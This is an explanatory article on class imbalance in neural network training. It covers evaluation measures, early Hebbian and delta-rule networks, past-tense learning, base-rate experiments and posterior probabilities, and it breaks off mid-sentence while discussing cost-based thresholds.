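# Class imbalance in training data and its effects on neural network outputs

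## What imbalanced training data are and how their effects are measured

Class imbalance is the unequal representation of categories in the data used to train a machine-learning system. For example, a neural network that sorts medical scans into "disease" and "no disease" is usually trained on far more scans of healthy patients than of sick ones. The category with more examples is the majority class, and the one with fewer is the minority class. A class's share of the examples is its class prior. A trained network's outputs reflect both how often each class occurred in training and what its members look like. A network trained mostly on scans of healthy patients will therefore tend to predict "no disease". This tendency may correctly reflect how rare the disease is, or it may mean that the network never learned to recognise it.

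*A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes imbalance as prevalent in many types of raw data. Fraudulent purchases might make up less than 0.1% of a set of card transactions, according to *Datasets*, a page of Google's machine-learning course. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* describes a satellite archive in which 41 of 937 images contain oil slicks. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's *Survey on deep learning with class imbalance* calls an imbalance intrinsic when it comes from natural frequencies, as when most patients are healthy, and extrinsic when it comes from the way people collected or stored the data. Extrinsic imbalance is riskier because the network may learn class frequencies that differ from those in the real world and apply them in use.

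### How a network produces an answer and learns from it

A neural network is a large formula built from simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a unit whose sum is −2.0. Its activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the unit outputs about 0.12. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training changes the weights and biases.

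The last layer of a classification network produces one score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a scan receives a logit of 2 for "no disease" and 0 for "disease". Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the probabilities are about 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. To make a decision, the system also needs a threshold, the probability above which it reports "disease". Google notes that this threshold is chosen by a person rather than learned in training.

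Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong an output is. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the patient above is healthy, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the patient is sick, it is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.

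A training step puts these pieces together:

1. The network processes a batch of examples and produces its probabilities (the forward pass).
2. The training program compares them with the correct labels and combines the losses over the batch.
3. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient (the backward pass).
4. Every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry. The learning rate is a small multiplier that sets the size of the move.

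With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, one epoch, a full pass over the training set, takes 20 training steps. When a class is rare, many batches may contain no examples of it. Google illustrates this with a toy dataset of 200 sunflowers and 2 roses, where most batches of 20 contain no roses. If batches are drawn at random, about 81% have none, so about four in five steps update the weights without any information about roses.

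### Classes, groups and long tails

The simplest form of imbalance lies between classes, as with disease and no disease. Counting the labels is enough to find it.

Imbalance between groups is harder to see because it involves both a label and another attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset named Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 60.0%. Comparing the number of waterbirds with the number of landbirds would not have revealed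 the problem. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, describes a related pattern that he calls within-class imbalance. Among patients labeled "sick", far fewer have botulism than a cold, and a classifier can do well on the class while failing on the rare illness.

A long tail is a distribution with a few very common classes and many rare ones. Words in text are the standard example. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 10,000th most common word appears about one ten-thousandth as often as the most common. A system that predicts the next word is in effect choosing among thousands of classes, with no natural boundary between majority and minority classes.

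### The imbalance ratio, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually summarize class imbalance with the imbalance ratio, the number of majority examples divided by the number of minority examples. With more than two classes, they divide the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) gives the example of ten classes, five with 5,000 images and five with 500, for a ratio of 10. The ratio would still be 10 if only one class had 500 images, so the paper also reports the fraction of minority classes.

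There is no agreed ratio above which a dataset counts as imbalanced. Weiss suggests that most practitioners would consider anything under 2:1 marginal, about 10:1 modest and above 1000:1 extreme, but he doubts that the milder cases are harmless. In data from an earlier study of twenty-six two-class problems, classifiers trained on sets with ratios between 5:1 and 10:1 had an error rate on the minority class more than ten times that on the majority class. But the problems differed in more than their ratios, and the gap does not prove that the classifiers learned badly, because a classifier that aims for the fewest errors should favour the more common class when the evidence is ambiguous.

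The ratio also doesn't measure how many examples there are. Weiss compares a dataset of 10,000 positives and 1,000,000 negatives with one of 10 positives and 1,000 negatives. Both have a ratio of 100, but 10 examples may be too few to show what a positive looks like, whereas 10,000 may be plenty. He calls a small share relative rarity and a small count absolute rarity. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar consider the count more important than the share.

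Buda and colleagues tested whether the effects of a class's small share of the training data are simply the effects of having too few examples. They trained networks on artificially imbalanced versions of standard image collections. In one comparison they repeated minority images until all classes were the same size, which changes the shares without adding new images. On handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), repetition improved the networks' ability to separate the classes in most conditions, so share has an effect of its own. Repetition did not restore the performance of networks trained on the full original data, which suggests that the missing images mattered too. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, repetition gave slightly worse results than doing nothing, though they warn that differences of that size may be noise.

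In their other comparison, they held the total number of images and the imbalance ratio fixed. They found a much larger drop when half the classes were equally small than when class sizes fell in even steps from largest to smallest, so total quantity cannot be the whole explanation. But the comparison does not separate the effect of minority classes having fewer images from the effect of their having a smaller share, because both changed together. For example, with a largest class of 5,000 images and a ratio of 10, the five smallest classes have 500 images each in the first arrangement and between 500 and 2,500 in the second.

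The effect of imbalance also depends on the difficulty of the task, so the imbalance ratio alone is a poor predictor of how much performance will drop. Buda and colleagues needed roughly 100 times as much imbalance on the digits as on the colour photographs to produce a similar drop in performance. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar report an older experiment by Japkowicz on artificial data, in which imbalance at any level did not harm performance on problems that a straight boundary could solve. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) describes a problem by three separate quantities: the class ratio, the number of examples relative to the number of input dimensions, and the distance between the classes relative to their spread.

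### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the fraction of examples that a classifier gets right. On a test set of 990 negatives and 10 positives, a classifier that labels every input negative has an accuracy of 990/1,000, or 99%, but finds no positives. This is called the accuracy paradox. It occurs because overall accuracy, as Weiss points out, is an average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by class size, so the negatives in this example count 99 times as much as the positives.

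Better measures start from four counts. True positives are positives that the classifier finds, and false negatives are positives that it misses. False positives are false alarms, and true negatives are negatives that it correctly leaves alone. From these come:

- Recall: true positives divided by all actual positives.
- Precision: true positives divided by everything that the classifier called positive.
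- Balanced accuracy: the average of recall and the fraction of actual negatives that the classifier got right.

Another classifier might find 6 of the 10 positives but raise 20 false alarms. It would miss 4 positives and classify 970 negatives correctly.

| Measure | Always "negative" | Finds 6 positives, 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 990/1,000 = 99.0% | 976/1,000 = 97.6% |
| Recall | 0/10 = 0% | 6/10 = 60% |
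| Precision | 0/0, undefined | 6/26 = 23.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | (0% + 100%)/2 = 50% | (60% + 98.0%)/2 = 79.0% |

The classifier that always predicts negative has higher accuracy, but which classifier is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The always-negative classifier makes 10 errors, all of them missed positives. The other makes 24 errors, of which 4 are missed positives and 20 are false alarms. The other classifier is better if a missed positive is more than 20/6, or about 3.3, times as harmful as a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet in medical diagnosis, where a false alarm may mean a further test and a missed positive may mean a death.

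None of these replacements is enough by itself. Recall does not count false alarms, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would score 100%. Precision depends on the class shares in the test set. If the second classifier kept the same error rates on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, its precision would rise from 23% to about 97%. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the class shares, but it gives a one-point change in accuracy on the 10 positives the same weight as a one-point change on the 990 negatives, which may not reflect how serious each kind of error is.

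All of these figures also depend on the threshold. The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) does not, because the curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, the fraction of negatives classified as positive, across all thresholds. ROC AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Buda and colleagues used it as their main measure. It can make a classifier look better than it is on heavily skewed data, an objection that Johnson and Khoshgoftaar take from Davis and Goadrich. If false alarms in the example doubled from 20 to 40, the false-alarm rate would rise only from 2% to 4%, while precision would fall from 23% to 13%.

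### Correct use of a frequency, or failure to learn

Training should teach a model both what each class looks like and how common each class is, but Google observes that standard training conflates the two. An output that leans towards the majority class may therefore result from what the model learned about the classes' features or about their frequencies, and it is often impossible to tell which from the final answers alone.

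For example, a network might give 26 of the 1,000 test examples in the table a 23% probability of being positive and the other 974 a probability of 0.4%. Six of the 26 and four of the 974 are positive, so the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. This agreement is called calibration. With a threshold of 50%, the network answers "negative" every time and is 99% accurate. With a threshold of 20%, it becomes the classifier in the right-hand column. The network gives the 26 examples a higher probability whichever threshold is used. Its answer is constant at 50% because combining the evidence for each example with the class prior gives a probability (the posterior probability) that is always below the threshold.

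A different network might give all 1,000 examples a probability of 1%. Like the first network, it would answer "negative" every time at the 50% threshold, and its average probability would match the overall frequency of positives. But its ROC AUC would be 0.5, against 0.79 for the first network, and no threshold would separate the positives from the negatives. An output of 1% for every example is right if the inputs contain nothing that distinguishes the two classes, but if they do contain such evidence, the network has failed to learn from it. The remaining question is how to tell whether a skewed output correctly reflects a class's frequency or shows that the network has not learned what the rarer class looks like.

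## How early networks learned correlations between input and output units

In a network with a single layer of weights, one can calculate by hand how much of an answer comes from the input and how much comes from the frequency of that answer in training. Psychologists and engineers studied such networks as models of learning and memory from about 1960 to the late 1980s. In one common design, called the pattern associator, every input unit connects directly to every output unit. In the simplest version, the output units are linear, which means that each outputs the weighted sum of its inputs.

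### The Hebb rule

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron helps to fire another, the connection from the first to the second should grow stronger. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on pattern associators, gives the usual mathematical version:

weight change = learning rate × input activity × output activity

During training, the program sets the input units to an example's input and the output units to the correct answer, called the target. It then applies the rule to every connection. If activities are +1 or −1, a weight rises when the two units it connects have the same activity and falls when they differ.

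If the weights start at zero, each one ends up equal to the learning rate times the sum of these products over all presentations. Dividing that sum by the number of presentations gives the average product. The table of average products for every pair of input and output units is the input-output correlation matrix, so the Hebb rule produces that matrix multiplied by a constant. When each unit's activity averages zero, the average product is the covariance of the two units. Dividing the covariance by both units' standard deviations gives their correlation. For units that are +1 half the time and −1 half the time, the average product equals the correlation.

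In the textbook's example, a network with two input units and one output unit trains on four patterns with a learning rate of 1 and learns which input predicts the output. One input unit agrees with the output unit in all four patterns, so its weight rises to 4. The other agrees in two patterns and disagrees in two, so its weight returns to 0.

The condition that activities centre on zero matters when classes are imbalanced. Suppose an input unit is +1 in every example. It cannot distinguish examples, and its covariance with the output unit is zero, but its average product with the output unit equals the average target. If nine targets are +1 and one is −1, that average is 0.8, and the weight grows in proportion to it. The weight from a unit that is always on therefore depends on how common each answer was. A bias works the same way, because it is equivalent to the weight from such a unit.

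### How a common answer spreads to similar inputs

Because the Hebb rule only adds products together, the network's response to any test input has an exact formula. Suppose that training pair l has the input i_l and the target o_l, and that the program presents it n_l times. Then the response to a test input i_t follows in three steps:

1. The weight from each input unit is the learning rate times the sum, over all pairs, of n_l × that unit's activity in i_l × o_l.
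2. The output is the sum, over all input units, of this weight times the unit's activity in i_t.
3. Regrouping the terms by training pair leaves, for each pair, n_l × o_l × the sum of the products of matching elements in i_l and i_t.

Dividing the last sum by the number of input units gives a measure of similarity, written (i_l·i_t). For patterns of +1s and −1s it is 1 if the two inputs are identical, −1 if they are opposites and 0 if they are uncorrelated, or orthogonal. The result is

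o_t = k Σ n_l o_l (i_l·i_t)

where k is the learning rate times the number of input units. The response is a blend of all the targets in the training set, and each target counts in proportion to the similarity of its input and the number of times it appeared. Orthogonal inputs do not affect each other's answers. When inputs overlap, the answer to one leaks into the answer to the other, which is called cross-talk.

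Suppose a network is trained on two inputs, A = (1, 1, 1, 1) with the target +1 and B = (1, 1, 1, −1) with the target −1. Their similarity is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If each appears once, the response to B is k(0.5 × 1 − 1) = −0.5k, where k is a positive constant, so it has the right sign. If A appears nine times and B once, the response to B is k(9 × 0.5 − 1) = +3.5k, which has the sign of the more common target.

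| Presentations of A and B | Response to A (target +1) | Response to B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +0.5k | −0.5k |
| 2 and 1 | +1.5k | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | +8.5k | +3.5k |

The error comes from the first three input units, which are on for both A and B and so cannot distinguish them. After nine presentations of A and one of B, the weight from each of these units is 9 − 1 = 8 times the learning rate, which reflects only that +1 was the more common target. The weight from the fourth unit is 9 + 1 = 10 times the learning rate, because that unit matches the target every time. When B appears, the fourth unit contributes −10 and the other three together contribute +24.

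B had the target −1 every time it appeared, so the input is unambiguous and this use of the class prior is incorrect.

According to the formula, if two training pairs have opposite targets and their inputs have a positive similarity s, the response to the rarer input has the wrong sign once the imbalance ratio exceeds 1/s. This limit is 2:1 at a similarity of 0.5 and 10:1 at 0.1. If the inputs are orthogonal, imbalance never changes the sign.

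### The delta rule

Cross-talk can cause errors in a Hebbian network even when the classes are balanced. In another textbook example, four patterns appear once each, two with the target +1 and two with −1. Only one of the four input units correlates with the output unit, so the other three get weights of zero. Because the remaining unit has the same activity in three of the patterns, the network gives all three the same output, even though one has the opposite target. Other weights would produce all four targets, but they are not proportional to the correlations between units.

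The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, replaces the output activity in the Hebb rule with the error:

weight change = learning rate × (target − output) × input activity

Under the Hebb rule, each presentation of input A adds the same amount to the weights, however well the network has already learned it. Under the delta rule, the changes shrink as the error on A shrinks, and they stop once the output equals the target. Each presentation of A also shifts the response to input B, by an amount proportional to the error on A and the similarity of the two inputs. Once the network has nearly learned A, further presentations of A therefore barely change the response to B, while presentations of B still change the weights because the error on B remains.

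With the delta rule, the network can learn both pairs exactly. The weights (0, 0, 0, 1) give +1 for A and −1 for B, whether A is as common as B or nine times as common. If weights exist that fit every training pair, the delta rule brings the error on each pair as close to zero as desired, provided the learning rate is small enough and training continues long enough.

When the weights start at zero, the first step of the delta rule in full-batch training gives the same result as the Hebb rule. Every output is zero, so the error on each pair equals its target. The program adds up the changes for the whole training set before it applies them, so the first step is the learning rate times the sum of target × input activity. After one step on nine As and one B, the response to B is +3.5k. If the program instead updates the weights after each presentation, the two rules agree only when the inputs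 are orthogonal and each appears once, because otherwise the early updates change the later errors.

With a learning rate of 0.025, k is 0.1 and the output for B is +0.35 after the first full-batch step. It falls below zero on the sixth step and reaches −0.9 on the thirty-sixth. With five As and five Bs per batch, the output for B is negative from the first step and reaches −0.9 after about eight steps. The imbalance does not change the final output here, but a network trained on the imbalanced batch for only five steps would get B wrong.

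Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, cite an analysis by Stone from 1986 for the link between the delta rule and linear regression, the standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from a weighted sum of others. The weights that the delta rule approaches are the regression coefficients that minimise the average squared error. Each reflects the correlation between an input unit and the output unit after correction for the correlations among the input units themselves. As an equation, the final weights satisfy

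weights × table of average products among input units = input-output correlation matrix

The Hebb rule uses only the right-hand side, so it makes the weights proportional to the average products of the input units with the target. In the nine-to-one example, these are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The delta rule also takes into account that the first three units are on whenever the fourth is on. The fourth unit's average products with the four input units are the same as the target's, so a weight of 1 on the fourth unit and 0 on the others gives all four averages.

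The same equation implies that the average outputs of a fully trained linear network with a bias match the class frequencies in the training set, even if individual answers are wrong. A bias acts as an input unit that is always on, and for such a unit the equation holds only when the average output equals the average target.

### When no weights fit every pair

A single layer of weights cannot fit every set of input-target pairs. If one input is a weighted sum of others, the network's output for it must be the same weighted sum of their outputs, whatever its target is. The network can therefore learn arbitrary targets only if its inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

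For example, suppose a network with two input units and no bias should output +1 for (1, 0), +1 for (0, 1) and −1 for (1, 1). The output for (1, 1) is always the sum of the other two outputs, so the network cannot meet all three targets. The delta rule approaches the weights with the smallest total squared error. Each presentation counts once in that total, so these weights depend on how often each pair appears. By symmetry, the two weights are equal whenever (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common.

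| Presentations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), target +1 | Output for (1, 1), target −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 9 and 1 | +0.73 | +1.45 |
| 1, 1 and 9 | −0.42 | −0.84 |

When (1, 1) is rare, its output has the wrong sign and is twice as large as the outputs for the common inputs. When (1, 1) is common, its output has the right sign and the outputs for the other two inputs have the wrong sign. Unlike the delay in learning B, this effect of frequency does not go away with longer training, because these outputs already minimize the squared error. A network with a hidden layer between input and output can fit all three targets. The delta rule cannot train hidden units, because the training data contain no targets for them, but backpropagation can.

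A compromise between conflicting targets is sometimes the correct output. For example, if the same input appears nine times with the target +1 and once with −1, no network can fit both targets. The output with the smallest squared error is their average over the ten examples, 0.8, which corresponds to a 90% probability of +1, the observed frequency.

### Regular and irregular verbs

The past tense of English verbs provided an early test of how a common pattern affects exceptions. Young children often use a few common irregular forms correctly at first, such as *came* and *went*. As their vocabulary grows, they begin to say *comed* or *camed*, then return to the correct forms over several years. Many linguists took the errors as evidence that children had acquired a rule. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a pattern associator to show that a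 network could produce the same sequence without storing a rule.

An early demonstration of how networks learn correlations between input and output units used a network with eight of each. Each input turned on one unit from {1, 2, 3}, one from {4, 5, 6} and one from {7, 8}. The regular output matched the input except that units 7 and 8 were swapped, so input 2-5-8 required output 2-5-7. One input, 1-4-7, was an exception whose required output was also 1-4-7. The network first trained on this exception and one regular pair, 20 times each, and then got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time.

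Rumelhart and McClelland next gave the network all 18 possible inputs, of which 17 were regular. After ten passes through the full set, it exchanged units 7 and 8 for the exception too. After 40 passes, it still got those two units wrong for the exception more than half the time. It took 500 passes to answer the exception correctly nearly every time. Unit 7 was on in nine of the inputs, and eight of them required output unit 8, so eight regular pairs pushed the same weights in the opposite direction from the exception. The network made progress on the exception once its errors on the regular pairs had become small, as the delta rule predicts.

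The full model had 460 input and 460 output units, which represented features of short sequences of sounds. An output unit turned on with a probability that depended on its weighted input, and its weights changed only when the unit gave the wrong answer. This is a version of the delta rule for units that are either on or off. The network made ten passes through the ten most frequent verbs, eight of which were irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, of which 334 were regular, and continued training for another 190 passes. The share of irregular verbs fell from 80% to 20% in a single step.

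Performance on the eight frequent irregular verbs dropped as soon as the new verbs were added. For about 20 passes, forms with an added *-ed* were stronger in the output than the correct forms. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end of training the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Each verb appeared once per pass throughout training, so *came* appeared just as often per pass during the drop as before it, but now alongside the new verbs. The drop was therefore an effect of each verb's smaller share of the training set, not of how many times the network was trained on it, although this result comes from a single simulation run.

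Pinker and Prince (1988) objected to the training vocabulary, among other things, in what Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) describe as the most influential of three long critiques published together in one journal. In the small demonstration, the ratio of regular to exceptional pairs jumps from 1:1 to 17:1. According to *Learning in PDP Models*, Pinker and Prince showed that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs stays at roughly 1:1 as vocabulary grows. If so, the sudden drop in the simulation came from the order in which Rumelhart and McClelland introduced the verbs, and children would not encounter the same jump. Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated how abrupt the change was, but they argued that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

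The objection is stronger against the network as a model of children than against the claim that frequency affects networks, because it assumes that changing the mix of verbs changes the network's answers. In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)* (1988), a letter to an online discussion list, Pinker and Prince denied having claimed that pattern associators could not learn the past tense rule in principle.

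Regular verbs can also dominate when the ratio stays at 1:1, because they all take the same ending, whereas irregular verbs change in many different ways. If a vocabulary grows from two regular and two irregular verbs to 100 of each, the number of verbs that reinforce *-ed* grows fiftyfold, while no other verb reinforces the past tense of an irregular verb whose change is unique. In a Hebbian network, cross-talk from the regular verbs would grow accordingly. The effect would be smaller under the delta rule, which makes no changes for verbs that the network already gets right, and for irregular verbs that share a pattern, such as *sing* and *ring*. *Learning in PDP Models* suggests a simulation of this kind as an exercise, with the condition that each new exception be idiosyncratic, since exceptions that shared a pattern would amount to a second rule.

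### Base rates in human and network judgement

Gluck and Bower tested whether people respond to unequal class frequencies as the delta rule predicts. They had reason to expect a match because the delta rule is essentially the same as the Rescorla-Wagner model, a 1972 account of animal conditioning. In that model, an animal learns about a signal only to the extent that the outcome surprises it. For instance, animals that have learned that a light predicts a shock learn almost nothing about a tone later added to the light, because they already expect the shock.

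In the first experiment, 19 people each diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned the correct diagnosis after each one. Of these patients, 75% had a common disease and 25% had a rare one. Patients could have up to four symptoms. Symptoms 1 to 4 had probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the rare disease and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in the common one. Gluck and Bower excluded patients with no symptoms. Symptom 1 was three times as likely in the rare disease, but the common disease was three times as frequent, so a patient with symptom 1 was equally likely to have either.

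The network had one input unit per symptom and one output unit, with a target of +1 for the rare disease and −1 for the common one. A positive weight therefore favours the rare disease. After training, the participants estimated the probability of the rare disease given each symptom by itself.

| Symptom | True probability of rare disease | Final weight in the network | Participants' average estimate |
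|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.43 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.77 | 0.22 |

Participants overestimated the probability of the rare disease for every symptom, but they took some account of the base rates, as psychologists call class priors. Their estimates lay between the true values and those they would have given if they had ignored the base rates, which were 0.75, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.25. Both the participants and the network treated symptom 1 as evidence for the rare disease. The Hebb rule would give this symptom a weight of zero, because it occurred equally often with each target. Under the delta rule, the weight depends on the other symptoms present. Patients with symptom 1 and the common disease usually had other symptoms that already pointed to the common disease, so little error remained to push the weight of symptom 1 down. Patients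 with symptom 1 and the rare disease had fewer other symptoms, so symptom 1 had to account for more of the target.

But the positive weight is not simply a mistake about frequencies, because the network represents absent and unknown symptoms the same way, with an activity of 0. For a patient who has symptom 1 and none of the others, the true probability of the rare disease is 0.67, which matches the participants' estimate. Participants may therefore have estimated this probability instead of the one Gluck and Bower asked for. Gluck and Bower considered this explanation but found that it did not fit the other symptoms. When patients had only symptom 2, participants chose the rare disease 25% of the time, yet they estimated its probability given symptom 2 at 46%.

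A second experiment, with 34 new participants, tested the prediction that symptoms compete. Gluck and Bower left symptom 1 unchanged but made symptom 2 a much better sign of the rare disease, with a probability of 0.9 in that disease and 0.1 in the common one. They made symptom 3 an equally good sign of the common disease. The network's weight for symptom 1 fell from 0.43 to 0.18, and participants' average estimate fell from 0.67 to 0.54, although the true probability was still 0.50. The fall in the estimates was statistically significant by only a modest margin, in a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction.

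The evidence for the delta rule is weaker in the diagnoses people made during training. In the last 50 trials of the first experiment, the network's predictions differed from the observed proportions of rare-disease choices by 0.07 on average. A simpler account, in which people learn the probability of each disease for each complete combination of symptoms and choose in proportion to it, was off by 0.03. The delta rule did better only on the estimates for single symptoms.

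A third experiment showed that the predictions also depend on how the network represents its inputs. Each patient had one symptom from each of four opposing pairs, such as diarrhoea or constipation. A network with a separate input unit for each of the eight symptoms predicted most of the 36 participants' estimates better than one with four units that switched between +1 and −1. In the four-unit network, the estimates for two opposing symptoms must add up to 1, but the participants' estimates did not.

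Gluck and Bower's main network had no bias, so the weights on the symptoms had to account for the difference in base rates. They also tried adding an input unit that was always on. Its weight strongly favoured the common disease, and the weights on the symptoms shifted towards the rare disease to compensate. The network then treated symptom 2 as evidence for the rare disease, which the participants had not done, and its predictions of their estimates were about twice as far off as the main network's.

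## How class frequencies enter the outputs of a fully trained network

If a network with hidden layers has enough units, unlimited training data and a training procedure that finds the lowest possible loss, its outputs are the posterior probabilities of the classes given the input. The class prior is one factor in those probabilities, and one can calculate its contribution exactly and remove it if necessary.

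### Why the lowest loss gives the posterior probability

Take one input that occurs many times in the training data and is positive in a fraction p of those cases. The target is 1 when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. The network's output, y, is the same every time because the input is the same. The average squared error on this input is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the output, and the term before it is zero only when y = p. The best output is therefore p, the fraction of cases in which the input is positive.

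The average cross-entropy loss is also lowest at y = p. The loss is −p ln y − (1 − p) ln(1 − y), and its slope with respect to y is (y − p)/(y(1 − y)), which is negative when y is below p and positive when y is above p.

This does not hold for every loss. The table shows the average loss for an input that is positive 10% of the time.

| Loss | Output 0 | Output 0.1 | Output 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
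| Squared error | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy | infinite | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Absolute error | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

When one case in ten is positive, absolute error is lowest at an output of 0, so a network trained with it would give the more common answer and lose the information about how often positive cases occur. Squared error and cross-entropy keep that information because they are lowest at 0.1.

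The loss on the training set is an average over all inputs. If the network can adjust its output for each input independently, it minimizes this loss by outputting the posterior probability for each input. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each output unit separately. It also applies to softmax outputs, because when the outputs must add up to 1, the average loss for an input, −Σ pᵢ ln yᵢ, is lowest when every yᵢ equals pᵢ.

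Richard and Lippmann (1991) gave short general proofs of the claim in their title, *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, for squared error and cross-entropy. They credit Duda and Hart (1973) with the two-class result for squared error, and Hampshire and Perlmutter (1990) with a proof for cross-entropy. They wrote the paper partly because many researchers still misread network outputs. For example, researchers often took an output of 0.3 as a sign that the network needed more training, when it may only mean that the classes overlap.

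To test how closely real networks match the theory, Richard and Lippmann also trained three kinds of network on artificial problems with a single input number and known posterior probabilities. With 4,000 training examples per class, the outputs followed the true values closely, and the choice of loss made little difference. The estimates were best for common inputs and worst for inputs that were rare in every class, because errors on rare inputs add little to the total loss. All classes were equally common in these simulations, so the results do not show how accurate the estimates are under imbalance. But a rare class whose examples lie apart from the others would have the same disadvantage as the rare inputs.

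### The class prior as a constant in the logits

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a class as

p(class | x) = p(x | class) × p(class) / p(x)

Here p(x | class), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing the input x among members of the class, and p(class) is the class prior. Dividing the equation for the positive class by the one for the negative class removes p(x). Taking logarithms then gives the log-odds:

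ln[p(positive | x) / p(negative | x)] = ln[p(x | positive) / p(x | negative)] + ln[p(positive) / p(negative)]

The first term on the right, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the input indicates the positive class, and it does not depend on how common either class is. The second term depends only on the class priors, so it is the same for every input. It is 0 when the classes are equally common, about −2.2 at an imbalance ratio of 9:1 and about −4.6 at 99:1. At 99:1, an input must be 99 times as likely among positives as among negatives before the posterior probability reaches 50%.

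In a network with two softmax outputs, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. In a fully trained network, the class prior therefore adds a constant to that difference, and the biases in the last layer can supply that constant.

Cross-talk in a Hebbian network can produce the wrong output for an input that always has the same target. In a fully trained network, class priors cannot change the output for such an input, because its likelihood under the other target is zero. The prior affects the output only for inputs that could belong to either class.

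### An example with two overlapping classes

Suppose that the input is a single number x, such as the result of a blood test on some scale. Among positives it follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and among negatives a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The log-likelihood ratio is

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

If the classes are equally common, the log-odds are 2x, and the network classifies an example as positive whenever x is above 0. Recall is about 84%, the share of positives that lie above 0. If only 1% of examples are positive, the log-odds are 2x − ln 99. The boundary moves to ln(99)/2, or about 2.30, and only about 10% of positives lie above it. A patient with x = 1, the average value for a positive, has an 88% posterior probability of being positive when the classes are equally common and 6.9% when only 1% of examples are positive.

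In a population of 10,000 people, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative. The network with the boundary at 2.30 misses nine in ten of the positives, yet no other classifier that uses x makes fewer errors on this population. In the last column of the table, a missed positive counts as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Rule | Positives found | False alarms | Total errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
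| Positive above 0 | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 | about 1,890 |
| Positive above 0.80 | 58 | 356 | 398 | about 1,200 |
| Positive above 2.30 | 10 | 5 | 95 | about 1,810 |
| Always negative | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |

The boundary at 2.30 gives an error rate of about 0.95%, compared with 1% for always answering "negative". Moving it back to 0 would find 74 more positives but also cause 1,566 more false alarms.

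The ROC AUC is about 0.92 for both class priors because adding a constant to the log-odds does not change the ranking of the inputs. The network has learned the same amount about the two classes in both cases.

The constant also helps to show whether a skewed output reflects a class's frequency or a failure to learn. Dividing each output by its class's share of the training data, then rescaling the outputs to add up to 1, removes the prior. In this example, the boundary returns to 0 and recall to 84%. If a network had instead given every input a 1% probability of being positive, the same correction would change every probability to 50%, leaving the positives indistinguishable from the negatives.

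Richard and Lippmann also suggest checking a network's average outputs over the training data against the class frequencies. A mismatch shows that the outputs are not accurate posterior probabilities, but a match is weak evidence that they are, because a network that outputs 1% on every input also passes if the class makes up 1% of the data.

### Choosing a threshold when errors have different costs

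Recall of 10% is the right result in this example only if the classes are as common in use as they were in training and a missed positive is exactly as harmful as a false alarm.

If the harms differ, the posterior probabilities are still correct, but 50% is the wrong threshold. Answering "positive" risks a false alarm, with probability 1 − p, and answering "negative" risks a miss, with probability p. The expected harm of answering "positive" is smaller when

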